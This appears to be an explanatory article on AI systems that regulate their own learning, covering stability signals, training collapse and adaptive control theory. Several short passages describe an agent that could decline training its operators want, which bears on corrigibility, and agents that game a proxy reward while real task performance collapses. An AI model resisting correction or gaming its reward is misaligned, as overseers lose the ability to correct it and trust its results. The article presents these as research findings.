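# AI systems that monitor and regulate their own learning: internal stability signals as safety mechanisms

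## What is a learning system that regulates its own learning?

A self-regulating learning system measures some property of its own training and uses the measurement to control how much more it trains. It may measure how much its recent prediction errors vary, how much training changes it, or how well it scores on a few test cases. When the measurement suggests that training is unstable, a mechanism called the regulator shrinks the next changes, blocks them, or undoes earlier ones. The idea predates modern machine learning, but it matters more now that some systems keep learning after people have begun to rely on them.

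A regulator of this kind can help keep learning stable, so that the system's errors and behaviour stay within bounds while it learns. A system can still learn the wrong things in a stable way, for example if its training data contains mistakes.

### Parameters, loss and updates

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Large neural networks have billions of them. To train a model, developers choose a loss function, which scores how badly the model does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss gives a slope for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little. The learning rule moves every parameter a short way against its slope. One such change is an update, and the learning rate is the number that scales its size. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for the learning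 rate:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · ∇L(θ(old))

A toy model with one parameter, w, and the loss w² shows how the step size α affects training. The slope of w² is 2w, so each update multiplies w by 1 − 2α. At α = 0.1 the factor is 0.8, and w shrinks smoothly towards zero, where the loss is lowest. At α = 1 the factor is −1, and a run that starts at w = 1 alternates between 1 and −1 forever. At α = 1.1 the factor is −1.2, and the same run goes to −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, and keeps growing in size. The gradient is correct in all three runs, and only the step size differs. In a real network nobody knows the safe step size in advance, and it changes during training, which is one reason to want a mechanism that adjusts the step size as the network learns.

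### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making decisions in sequence (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). It trains an agent that acts on an environment and receives rewards. The agent might be a robot that maintains the pumps in a factory. Every hour it oils a pump, tightens it, replaces a part or leaves it alone. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. After each action it receives a reward, which in this case is a number from a vibration sensor that is higher the more smoothly the pump runs. Because the benefit of a repair may appear only much later, the robot also learns a value estimate, V, which predicts the total reward still to come from a given situation.

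The robot does not have to wait until the end of a pump's life to correct that prediction. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains, temporal-difference learning corrects it at every step, using the reward just received and the estimate for the next situation. The gap between the two sides is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the estimate for a pump was 10, the reward is 1 and the estimate an hour later is 8. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 7.2 − 10 = −1.8. The outcome was worse than predicted, so training lowers the estimate.

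Many experiments on self-regulation start from a learning rule called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO to improve a policy from batches of recent experience while discouraging large changes in any one update. PPO divides the probability of an action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, which was 0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's best-performing setting.

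### Frozen models and models that go on learning

With most models, developers train a policy, freeze it when they deploy it, and retrain it once its performance has slipped. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" in *Position*. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, worked this way.

A model is easier to certify if its weights are frozen. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes lost certification as the main drawback of learning in deployment, ahead of computing time. Benchmark reports, integration tests and outside sign-offs all apply to one particular set of weights, and a single update produces a different set.

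Behdin and her co-authors argue that a system should never stop learning if it still receives a reward in use and faces a world too complex for any finite training phase. Hardware ages, goals change, and the system's own actions alter the situations it meets. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions in cycles of one and a half to two hours. Another is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed in 2021 to match drivers to riders, which updated itself from the results. Its developers conceded that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult" and ran extensive experiments before the global launch. Behdin and her colleagues picked these cases because they went well, so the cases show that continual learning can work in a business but give little evidence of how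 often it fails.

People can inspect a frozen model after training, before anyone uses it. When a model learns in use, its updates take effect without that inspection unless its developers build in a pause, and an internal regulator may be the only safeguard against bad data changing the working system.

### How learning becomes unstable

Divergence means parameters or errors grow without limit, as w did at α = 1.1. Oscillation means they swing back and forth without settling, as when the robot replaces every part one week and none the next. In a collapse, performance drops suddenly and stays down. A robot that has kept its pumps running for months might train on one batch of corrupt readings and stop maintaining them altogether.

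Drift is slow change in one direction, made up of steps that each look harmless. If every update raises the vibration level the robot tolerates by 0.1%, that level will be 2.7 times as high after a thousand updates. A check that compares each update only with the previous one can miss drift altogether, whereas divergence soon shows up in almost any measurement.

### A sensor, an estimator and an actuator

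A learning system that regulates its own learning needs a closed loop with three parts: a sensor that computes a signal, an estimator that checks whether the signal is normal, and an actuator that changes how the system learns. That change then affects the next signal. In *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) explain regulation in general by contrasting a thermometer, which reports a room's temperature, with a thermostat, which brings the room back to a set point. The contrast also applies to learning. An engineer who plots the loss on a screen is measuring the learning process, but regulating it requires the full loop.

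*Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026), a manuscript not yet peer reviewed, describes a training controller that has all three parts in a few lines of code. Its sensor measures the loss on 16 fixed examples that the training does not use. The estimator subtracts a moving average of earlier accepted measurements from this loss, and the actuator rejects the update if the difference exceeds a set tolerance. This signal is an external probe, meaning a measurement on data that the learner is not optimising. Other regulators use an internal signal, which comes from the learner's own states, errors or updates, such as the variance of its temporal-difference errors. Internal signals need no test data, so they work where none is available, but they provide no outside check.

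The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early machine of this type, the homeostat, in 1948 and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and the current from each unit pushed the magnets of the other three. The machine kept its settings as long as the magnets stayed near the centre. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a switch stepped to another set of values, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. The machine tested only for stability and kept the first combination that brought the magnets back to the centre. Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons someone has reversed. The automatic pilot would keep increasing the plane's roll, while a homeostat would change its settings until the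 plane levelled.

### What a regulator can do

Suppose a wire in the robot's vibration sensor works loose and some of the readings become wildly wrong. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) uses a maintenance agent with faulty sensors to motivate a design in which the learning rate is scaled by a trust variable, a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how reliable recent learning seems. The paper offers this example as an illustration and does not test it. The example is equally useful for comparing the four actions a regulator can take.

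Throttling reduces the size of updates without stopping them. If the regulator cuts the learning rate to a tenth, ten readings move the policy about as far as one did before, whether the readings are good or bad.

With gating, the regulator accepts or rejects a proposed update as a whole. *Automated Controller Calibration by Kalman Filtering* (2021) describes a way to tune a controller while it runs, with the option of accepting a new parameter value only if it satisfies a stability condition. The robot's regulator might test each proposed update on recorded pump faults with known remedies and discard the update if the score fell. However, a batch of readings usually contains both true and false ones, so rejecting an update also discards some sound lessons.

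Freezing stops all updates for a time. The robot keeps using its current policy, and the false readings no longer change it. But if the factory installs a new type of pump in the meantime, the robot won't learn about that either. A person or a rule then has to decide when learning restarts. The 2021 calibration method instead freezes when updates have become too small to matter. It may restart if the proposed updates grow again, so it has to keep computing updates that it doesn't apply.

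Rollback restores an earlier saved state of the learner. If the wire came loose on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's state removes the damage but also loses anything useful the robot learned on Monday. If the wire is still loose, the restored robot will learn the same errors again. As Or points out, a complete restoration has to cover the optimizer, the software that computes the updates, as well as the parameters. Common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and a bad batch affects those averages too. Or's own controller tests each update before accepting it and saves the state after every acceptance, so it never goes back further than the last accepted step. He calls this response a rollback, but in the terms used here it is gating.

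All four depend on the fault showing up in the signal. Suppose instead that the sensor sticks at "smooth" and gives a reward of 1 every hour, whatever the robot does. With γ = 0.9, the value estimate settles at 10, after which every temporal-difference error is 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The learning is stable, even though repairing a pump no longer increases the robot's reward. A regulator that monitors the variance of those errors would therefore make no correction, although a technician with a hand-held vibration meter would find the fault in minutes.

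### Where the regulator sits

Some regulators are part of the update rule itself. PPO's fixed band is a simple example, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a stabiliser in language model training too. Schulman and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts itself. After each policy update, it measures how far the new policy's choices differ from the old policy's. It doubles the penalty on change if the difference exceeds 1.5 times a target, and halves the penalty if the difference falls below the target divided by 1.5. They tested the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without any limit the average was −0.39, largely because of a very poor result on one task. The self-adjusting penalty reached 0.74 at best, and the fixed band reached 0.82. The test was modest,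 with three runs per task, but it suggests that an adaptive limit may not work better than a fixed one.

A regulator can also be a separate supervisor, as Or's is. It monitors learning from outside without changing the learning rule, so developers can add it to an existing system and have it store saved states. They can also run it on a slower clock so that it changes more slowly than the learning it regulates, which engineers call timescale separation. Zhang and colleagues write about an agent's self-doubt, but their mechanism also counts as a separate supervisor because a fixed formula, not the agent's policy, sets the learning rate.

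Developers could let an agent help regulate its learning by making learning one of its own actions. A maintenance robot could then choose whether to train on the day's readings, just as it chooses what to oil or tighten. The reward that shapes its repairs would also shape its choices about learning, including any choice to skip training its operators want it to do. Self-regulation therefore bears on corrigibility, a system's openness to being corrected or changed by the people responsible for it.

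### Learning slowly and acting cautiously

A regulator of learning does not by itself make a system careful, wherever it is located. If the learning rate falls to zero, the robot's arm still moves as fast and replaces as many parts as before. The "cautious" mode that Zhang and colleagues describe for their maintenance agent lowers the learning rate but does not determine how boldly the agent acts on what it has already learned. Methods for safe reinforcement learning often forbid or penalise dangerous actions instead, while learning continues.

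Some stability controllers regulate only a system's actions, not its learning. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes one that predicts what evidence an action or a call to a software tool should produce, compares the prediction with the result, and starts a recovery procedure when the average discrepancy over a recent window grows too large. Like a regulator of learning, it has a sensor, an estimator and an actuator, but its actuator corrects the system's working state and doesn't change its parameters. For the robot with the loose wire, this kind of caution might mean calling a technician before replacing an expensive part. The robot could do that without lowering its learning rate, and freezing its learning would not guarantee that it did.

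## Which internal signals show that learning is becoming unstable?

A regulator can respond only to faults that change the signal it measures. Engineers can choose from at least eight internal signals, and each misses some kinds of failure.

### Gradient norm

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient, treated as an arrow with one coordinate per parameter:

‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

Monitoring the gradient norm takes almost no extra computation, because training computes the gradient anyway. A sudden rise means that the loss has become very steep at the current parameters, or that a batch contains extreme values. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook on training language models by reinforcement learning, describes a failure in which the norm reaches about a million at the first update because a limit on policy change was wrongly carried over from a different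 algorithm. In that case the norm correctly shows that training is unstable, but too late to serve as a warning.

A fall in the gradient norm is harder to interpret, because gradients shrink both when a model nears the lowest loss it can reach and when it has stopped learning because something went wrong. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model whose policy changed drastically in a single update, the twentieth of that training round. Over the next 50 updates, the gradient norm was about 0.003, down from about 0.15 before that update, and the model learned nothing more about its task. An alarm set only for high norms would not have gone off during those 50 updates.

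### Size of the update

The size of an update is the length of the change in the parameters:

‖Δθ‖ = ‖θ(new) − θ(old)‖

In plain gradient descent, the size of an update is the learning rate times the gradient norm. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also divides each parameter's step by a running average of how large its recent gradients were. If every gradient grows tenfold and stays there, Adam's updates end up about as large as before. A rise in update size therefore shows that the parameters are moving faster, which a rise in gradient norm may not.

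The size of each update doesn't show whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction. A hundred updates of size 1 in random directions carry the parameters about 10 units from where they started, while a hundred in the same direction carry them 100. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a collapse that seems to come from updates adding up in one direction. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a method related to PPO that generates several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. To save time, the team let an older copy of the model generate the answers and refreshed that copy every 8, 16 or 32 updates.

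When the team's two small Llama models collapsed, they did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 updates at 10⁻⁷. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in every case, so a regulator that cut the rate tenfold would have made each update smaller but might only have postponed the collapse. Cutting the rate did prevent collapse when the learning rate multiplied by the refresh interval was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The team ran most settings only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

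### Sharpness and the simplest stability limit

Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it is largest. For one parameter, curvature is the second derivative, or how fast the slope changes. With many parameters, curvature depends on the direction, and a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian describes it in every direction. Sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue.

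It matters because it limits the learning rate. Take the loss ½λθ², whose curvature is λ everywhere and whose slope is λθ. One update gives:

θ(new) = θ − αλθ = (1 − αλ) · θ

Every update multiplies θ by the same factor. θ shrinks only if that factor is between −1 and 1, so learning is stable only while the learning rate α, which many papers write as η, is below 2/λ. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.2. At α = 0.15 the factor is −0.5, so each update moves θ to the other side of zero but half as far away. At α = 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 updates θ is about 117 times as large as it was. The toy loss w² has a curvature of 2, so its limit is α = 1, the learning rate at which the run alternated between 1 and −1 forever.

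*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows that, on a quadratic loss with many parameters, the same calculation applies separately to each principal direction of curvature. In its example, the curvatures are 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 works in both directions, but 0.11 diverges along the first, even though the limit for the second is 2. The limit also depends on the optimizer. A common form of momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, raises the limit on sharpness from 2/α to 3.8/α at a typical setting.

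### The edge of stability

Ordinary networks can keep learning after sharpness reaches 2/α, so an alarm set at that value could go off during successful training. Cohen and colleagues found this when they trained image classifiers by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient from the whole training set. Sharpness rose until it reached 2/α and then hovered at or just above that value, a regime they named the edge of stability. In one run with α = 0.01, where the limit is 200, the parameters began to swing more and more widely along the sharpest direction after the crossing. About 215 updates later the loss spiked, then resumed falling, though unevenly.

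When the learning rate was lowered partway through a run, sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped only at the new, higher limit. If a regulator cut the learning rate whenever sharpness reached the limit of 2/α, each cut would keep sharpness below the limit only temporarily, and the regulator could go on cutting until learning was very slow. In one comparison, a run with a learning rate low enough to stay below the limit throughout needed 3,700 updates, while a run with a higher learning rate needed 1,000.

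The 2/λ rule predicts divergence because it assumes the curvature is the same everywhere. The loss √(1 + θ²) has a curvature of 1 at the bottom, but its sides are nearly straight. A learning rate of 2.2 is over the limit of 2, so a small θ grows at first. But the slope never exceeds 1, and θ settles into a swing between about 0.46 and −0.46. A network can swing like this along one direction while its loss keeps falling along others. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function whose loss oscillates and then converges at a sharpness just below 2/α. *Edge Flow* (2026) reproduces the loss spikes and the rise and fall of sharpness with a continuous-time model.

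Most training computes gradients from small batches, and Cohen and colleagues note that sharpness then does not settle at a fixed value. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for training at the edge of stability in language models of up to 787 million parameters, trained with small batches and a variant of Adam. At saved points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and simulated further updates at several learning rates. In one case the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the learning rate used in training and diverged at 1.2 times. Most of the saved points were similarly close to the limit, but the effect disappeared when the learning rate or the batch size was small enough.

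The same study found directions in which the loss curves downwards, as on a saddle. Under the quadratic approximation, no learning rate is safe in these directions. For example, with λ = −1 and α = 0.1, the factor is 1.1. The real training runs remained stable despite these directions, which can't be detected from the largest curvature. A sharpness alarm would thus go off during much of healthy training, and an engineer would need another sign of instability, such as a loss that spikes and doesn't come back down.

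### Divergence between successive policies

A tiny change in parameters can alter an agent's behaviour a great deal, and a large one may barely alter it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change in behaviour directly. For one situation, summing over the possible actions a, it is:

KL = Σ π_old(a) · log( π_old(a) / π_new(a) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a. Suppose the maintenance robot oils a pump half the time and tightens it the other half. A shift to 60/40 gives a divergence of 0.02, and a shift to 90/10 gives 0.51. A spike in divergence means one update has changed behaviour abruptly. The drastic update in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* coincided with a divergence of 0.105. PPO's self-adjusting variant uses the divergence to set its penalty.

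This measurement can miss drift, so Verma recommends also tracking the distance to a fixed reference copy of the model. In one of the failure patterns he catalogues, that distance keeps growing while the training reward rises and scores on held-out tests fall, typically between training steps 100 and 300.

The training setup itself can also cause high divergence. When Verma used a compressed, lower-precision copy of a model to generate training answers, 18.6% of the probability ratios between the copy and the original fell outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. The compression caused the difference, and the generated text could still look fine.

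### Variance of temporal-difference errors

The variance of the temporal-difference error δ over the last n steps is:

Var(δ) = (1/n) · Σ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

where δ̄ is the mean of those errors. The variance rises when value estimates contradict one another or when rewards become erratic, as they would with the loose wire in the robot's sensor. Some self-doubting agents use this signal to set their learning rate.

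High variance in the errors may only reflect randomness in the environment. If a reward is 1 or −1 at random, the variance stays at 1 even when the value estimates are perfect. The variance can also be low when the estimates are wrong. If every error is −2, the variance is zero although the agent overestimates the outcome every time. Monitoring the mean error too would reveal that problem, but not the sensor stuck at "smooth", where every error is 0.

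### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) · log π(a)

The entropy of a policy with two actions is 0.693 when both are equally likely and 0 when the policy always picks the same one. Entropy normally falls as an agent learns what works. A very early or very fast fall, called entropy collapse, means the agent has stopped trying alternatives. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) treats entropy collapse as a practical indicator of wider failure in GRPO training, but cautions that a later collapse alone does not show that learning has become more stable.

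High entropy does not guarantee safety either. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studied networks trained without labelled answers and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. In the runs that collapsed, the reward reached its maximum while accuracy fell to chance, because the network gave the same answer to every input. Raising the initial entropy made this collapse more likely.

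### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different starting parameters. If each model f_k predicts how the situation s will change after action a, their disagreement is:

U(s, a) = ‖ Var_k [ f_k(s, a) ] ‖

This is the variance across the models' predictions for each quantity, combined into one length. A rise suggests that the situation is unlike the models' training data.

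Li argues in *RSCA* that disagreement among the members of an ensemble is a better safety signal than a policy's own entropy. Entropy measures how decisively a policy chooses, not whether it has learned enough about the situation. Training that favours decisive choices pushes entropy towards zero. If conditions then change, the policy can keep choosing just as decisively and be wrong, so entropy can be low when a high reading would be most useful to a regulator. Ensemble disagreement avoids this problem because nothing in the policy's training rewards the ensemble's members for agreeing.

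Li tested the idea on small simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart while gravity rose from 9.8 to 15 m/s². The signal determined when the agent switched from a quick policy to a slower planner, so it regulated the agent's actions, not its learning. With ensemble disagreement as the signal, the agent used the planner in 2% of episodes early in training, in none once the models had learned normal conditions, and in 60% when conditions shifted. With entropy as the signal, it used the planner in 99.5% of episodes.

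That failure is the opposite of the one Li's argument predicts. The quick policy had barely trained, so it chose almost at random and its entropy stayed near the maximum. This kept the planner switched on, which left the policy with little practice and kept its entropy high. Li also penalised entropy deliberately, while many standard methods reward it to encourage exploration, and he does not claim that those methods share the flaw. The results are also inconsistent, since a measure of how far the switching lags behind changing conditions is 0.65 in the main experiment but at most 0.061 in a follow-up test. The tests support the claim that entropy can mislead, but they are weak evidence for the ensemble.

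Disagreement within an ensemble can also miss errors, because models that train on the same bad data can make the same mistake. Five value networks that learned from the stuck vibration sensor would all predict a value of 10 for a failing pump, and their disagreement would be zero.

### Share of inactive units

In many networks each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. If the sum is negative for every example, the unit always outputs 0 and its gradient is 0 as well, so updates stop changing its incoming weights. The signal is a simple fraction, measured on a batch of examples:

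inactive share = (units that output 0 on every example) / (all units)

A rising share of inactive units suggests that the network is losing plasticity, its ability to learn from new data. If the share climbed from 5% to 40% over several months, a robot might still look after its old pumps well but struggle to learn about a new pump model. The signal is better for detecting slow decline than sudden collapse. It misses networks whose units are all active but duplicate one another. It can also raise a false alarm, since a unit that responds only to a rare fault looks inactive in any batch without that fault.

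### How early the warning comes

A regulator needs lead time between the signal and the damage. This is difficult to get when training collapses late, because the run looks healthy for so long beforehand. *C3* (2026) describes a language-model agent, trained to shop in a simulated online store, whose success rate dropped from 69.0% to 11.2%. The numbers of searches and tracked invalid actions stayed fairly steady, but the last block of reasoning became repetitive and ran on until it exceeded the length limit.

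Song and colleagues tested whether the cosine of the angle between successive gradients could warn of instability. It is near 1 when two gradients point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. In runs close to the stability boundary, the cosine first fell to the level of healthy runs and rose only around the time the reward dropped, so a long period of low cosine did not prove that a run was stable. Rewards were no better as a guide, since they often improved before a collapse.

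Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, saw the opposite change in a related measure, the agreement between gradients. It dropped immediately after they deliberately disturbed training runs, for example by spiking the learning rate or adding noise to the weights, so an alarm set to detect a rise would have missed it.

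No single indicator was reliable, so the team trained a monitoring network on undisturbed runs to condense gradients, losses and optimizer statistics into a few numbers, which they call a meta-state. In the runs that collapsed, the meta-state left its normal range before performance fell. They found this by looking back at a fixed window before each known collapse, and they do not claim to predict failures. They also caused the disturbances themselves, so it is still unknown whether the meta-state would leave its normal range before a collapse that develops on its own.

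The early-warning rule in Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) caught all three collapses in runs held back for testing, 13 to 73 steps in advance. It raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. The result is encouraging, but a rule that catches only half of all collapses would still catch all three one time in eight.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms matter more when the danger is rare. Suppose 1 update in 10,000 is destabilising, and a detector flags 99% of the destabilising updates and 1% of the harmless ones. In a million updates, it flags 99 of the 100 destabilising ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is correct.

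That may or may not be acceptable, depending on how the regulator responds. If it discards each flagged update, it loses about 1% of the harmless ones, which may be tolerable. If it freezes learning until a person investigates, that person will get about a hundred false alarms for each real one and may well stop looking closely.

Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their mistakes are independent. With two detectors of the same quality, false alarms fall to about 100 per million updates while correct alarms fall only to 98, so nearly half the alarms are correct. However, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because one unusual but harmless batch can raise both the gradient norm and the policy divergence.

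Averaging a signal over time also removes false alarms but slows the response. In Li's noisiest test, a switch without memory changed mode about 25 times per episode, and one that averaged its recent readings changed once. But when gravity rose to its highest level, the averaging version failed in 20% of episodes, while the version without memory never failed.

### Keeping the signal out of the reward

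A signal also has to be independent of what the learner is optimising. Wang rewarded language-model agents in simulated household tasks for correctly predicting what they would observe next. In the runs that collapsed, prediction accuracy, which might seem to show that an agent understands its surroundings, rose to nearly 100% while success at the tasks fell to almost nothing. The agents had found behaviour that had predictable results but accomplished nothing. This is a practical case of the "dark room" puzzle in philosophy, which is about why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in an empty dark room.

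Wang attributes the small prediction reward's strong effect to a step in GRPO that divides rewards by their spread within the group. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn only prediction rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives scores of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards ten times smaller would give the same four scores, so shrinking the prediction reward did not help. When Wang removed the division, the agents performed about as well as agents without the prediction reward.

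An ordinary training reward can become an unreliable signal in the same way. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the model's internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds of training, but its scores on outside tasks collapsed after the second round. A regulator that treated the rising reward as evidence of healthy learning would have let training continue.

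## What did engineers learn from controllers that adjust themselves?

Since the 1950s, control engineers have built machines that learn while they operate, and they soon found that the learning itself could make a machine unstable. An ordinary feedback controller measures an error, such as the gap between an aircraft's actual and intended pitch rate, and applies a correction equal to the error multiplied by a number called the gain. An adaptive controller also changes its gain in response to the error.

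In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace adaptive control to autopilots for fast aircraft, which fly in conditions too varied for a single fixed gain. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, moves the gain down the slope of the squared error, much as gradient descent moves a network's parameters. The rule can become unstable if too much time passes between measuring the error and adjusting the gain, so engineers began looking for rules they could prove were stable.

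### A gain that adjusts itself

Suppose a controller has to hold a quantity x at zero, and x changes at the rate:

ẋ = ax + u

The dot means "rate of change", u is the controller's correction, and a is a property of the system that the engineer does not know. If a is positive, x grows by itself, much as an upright stick topples faster the further it leans. With the correction u = −kx, the rate becomes (a − k)x, so x shrinks only if the gain k is larger than a. The engineer can let the controller find a large enough gain with this rule, where γ sets how fast it learns:

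k̇ = γx²

With a = 1, γ = 10, and starting values x = 1 and k = 0, both x and k grow at first. Once k passes 1, x starts to shrink. As x approaches zero, the learning fades out, leaving k at about 4.3.

To prove that the rule always works, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that cannot be negative and that never increases as the system runs. Here it is:

V = ½x² + (k − k*)² / (2γ)

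where k* is any fixed number above a. The rate of change of V comes to −(k* − a)x², which is never positive. Neither x nor k can therefore grow without limit, and x has to approach zero.

The proof does not show that the controller learns the value of a. If x starts at 0.1 instead of 1, k ends at about 2.05, although a is 1 in both runs. Both gains stabilise the system, but they depend on the size of the first disturbance.

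### Why noise makes the gain climb

Real sensors are noisy. Suppose the noise keeps the mean square of the measured x at 0.01 even when the system is at rest. The rule then adds 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 to the gain k every second, or 360 every hour. Because the rule squares x, positive and negative noise both raise k, and nothing in the rule can lower it.

A high gain does no harm in the engineer's equation, but the equation leaves out the delay before each correction takes effect in a real machine. If that delay is a hundredth of a second, the loop becomes unstable once the gain k exceeds about 156, which happens after about 25 minutes. Until then x stays small and the controller seems to work well. Afterwards x swings more and more widely, which makes k rise even faster.

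Annaswamy and Fradkov explain this drift as wind-up, a familiar problem in controllers that add up past errors. A steady disturbance keeps adding to the total, which has no upper limit.

### Rohrs's counterexample

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that adaptive controllers with proofs of stability can become unstable when the system differs slightly from the designer's model. The model had a single slow response, written 2/(s + 1). The simulated system also had a fast, well-damped response, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which dies away in a fraction of a second and might reasonably be left out by a designer.

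In the designer's model, the loop is stable at any positive feedback gain. With the fast response included, the loop becomes unstable at a gain of about 17, where it oscillates roughly two and a half times a second. In the simulations, small persistent disturbances made the gains drift until they crossed the stability limit.

The proofs were correct, but they applied only to systems that matched the model. *Adaptive Control* (2024), a textbook, lists the work among several examples in which unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances destabilise an adaptive controller. It also states that the ideal case assumes the engineer knows the system's delay, an upper limit on its complexity, and whether a positive correction pushes the output up or down.

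### Dead zones, leakage and projection

The standard repairs all limit learning. One of them, the dead zone, stops learning while the error is small. Suppose the controller in the example ignores every reading between −0.3 and 0.3, three times the typical size of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, about 1 reading in 370 still falls outside the dead zone, and the gain rises by about 11 an hour instead of 360. To stop the drift entirely, the engineer must make the dead zone wider than the largest disturbance, which requires knowing how large that disturbance can be. The controller also learns nothing from real errors small enough to fall inside the dead zone.

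Leakage, or σ-modification, makes the gain decay in proportion to its own size:

k̇ = γx² − σk

With σ = 0.01, the noise adds 0.1 to the gain k each second and the leak removes 0.01k, so k settles near 10, far below the limit of 156. But if the noise stopped, the leak would continue, and k would fall from 10 to 1 in about four minutes. The system is unstable when k is below 1, so as k kept falling, any small error would grow, perhaps to about 0.3, before learning raised k again. Eventually x would settle near 0.03, not at zero.

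The formula for that remaining error, √(σa/γ), contains a, which the engineer doesn't know. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) raises the same objections to leakage for a wider class of systems: it handles sudden changes poorly and leaves an error whose size depends on the unknown parameter. An engineer also can't treat the controller's parameter as a reliable estimate of the true one. The paper instead recommends combining a dead zone with a form of throttling, in which learning slows as the gain grows.

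Kumpati Narendra and Annaswamy proposed e-modification in 1987. It scales the leak by the size of the error:

k̇ = γx² − μ|x|k

The leak stops when the error is zero, so a quiet period no longer erases what the controller has learned. Noise keeps the leak going, and with μ = 0.125 the gain in the example again settles near 10. The leak also pulls a good gain towards zero whenever some error remains, whatever its cause.

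Projection keeps the parameters inside limits that the engineer chooses. With an upper limit of 50, the gain in the example climbs to that limit in about eight minutes and stays there, safely below 156. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) states that projection alone typically keeps a controller stable under bounded noise and some unmodelled dynamics. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that projection keeps every signal bounded for a class of systems with unmodelled dynamics, and demonstrates the result on Rohrs's counterexample.

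Engineers have to know roughly where the right parameter values lie before learning starts. The projection rule in *Adaptive Systems with Closed-loop Reference Models* (2012), for instance, requires a known upper limit on the true parameters. If the limit is too low, the controller can't reach a gain that works, and if it is too high, the gain can still drift into the unstable range. Engineers also can't learn anything about the system from a gain that has drifted to its limit, since it would have ended there anyway.

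### Bursting and informative inputs

A controller can perform well for a long time, go wrong briefly, and then recover without anyone intervening. Engineers call this bursting. Annaswamy and Fradkov illustrate it with a system whose next output is ay + bu, where y is the present output. The controller has two adjustable parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and applies the correction:

u = −θ₁y + θ₂ · (target)

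If a = 0.5, b = 1 and the target is always 1, the next output is (0.5 − θ₁)y + θ₂, and the controller keeps an output of 1 unchanged whenever θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5. If θ₁ is 0.5, it removes any deviation from 1 in one step. If θ₁ is 1.4, the deviation changes sign and shrinks by a tenth at each step, which is slower but still stable. If θ₁ is 1.6, the deviation changes sign and grows by a tenth at each step.

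While the output stays at 1, all these settings give zero error, so small disturbances can move the parameters from one setting to another, and the adaptation rule doesn't push them back. Once θ₁ passes 1.5, the output starts to swing. The rule uses the new information from these swings to correct the parameters. The output then settles, and the drift can begin again.

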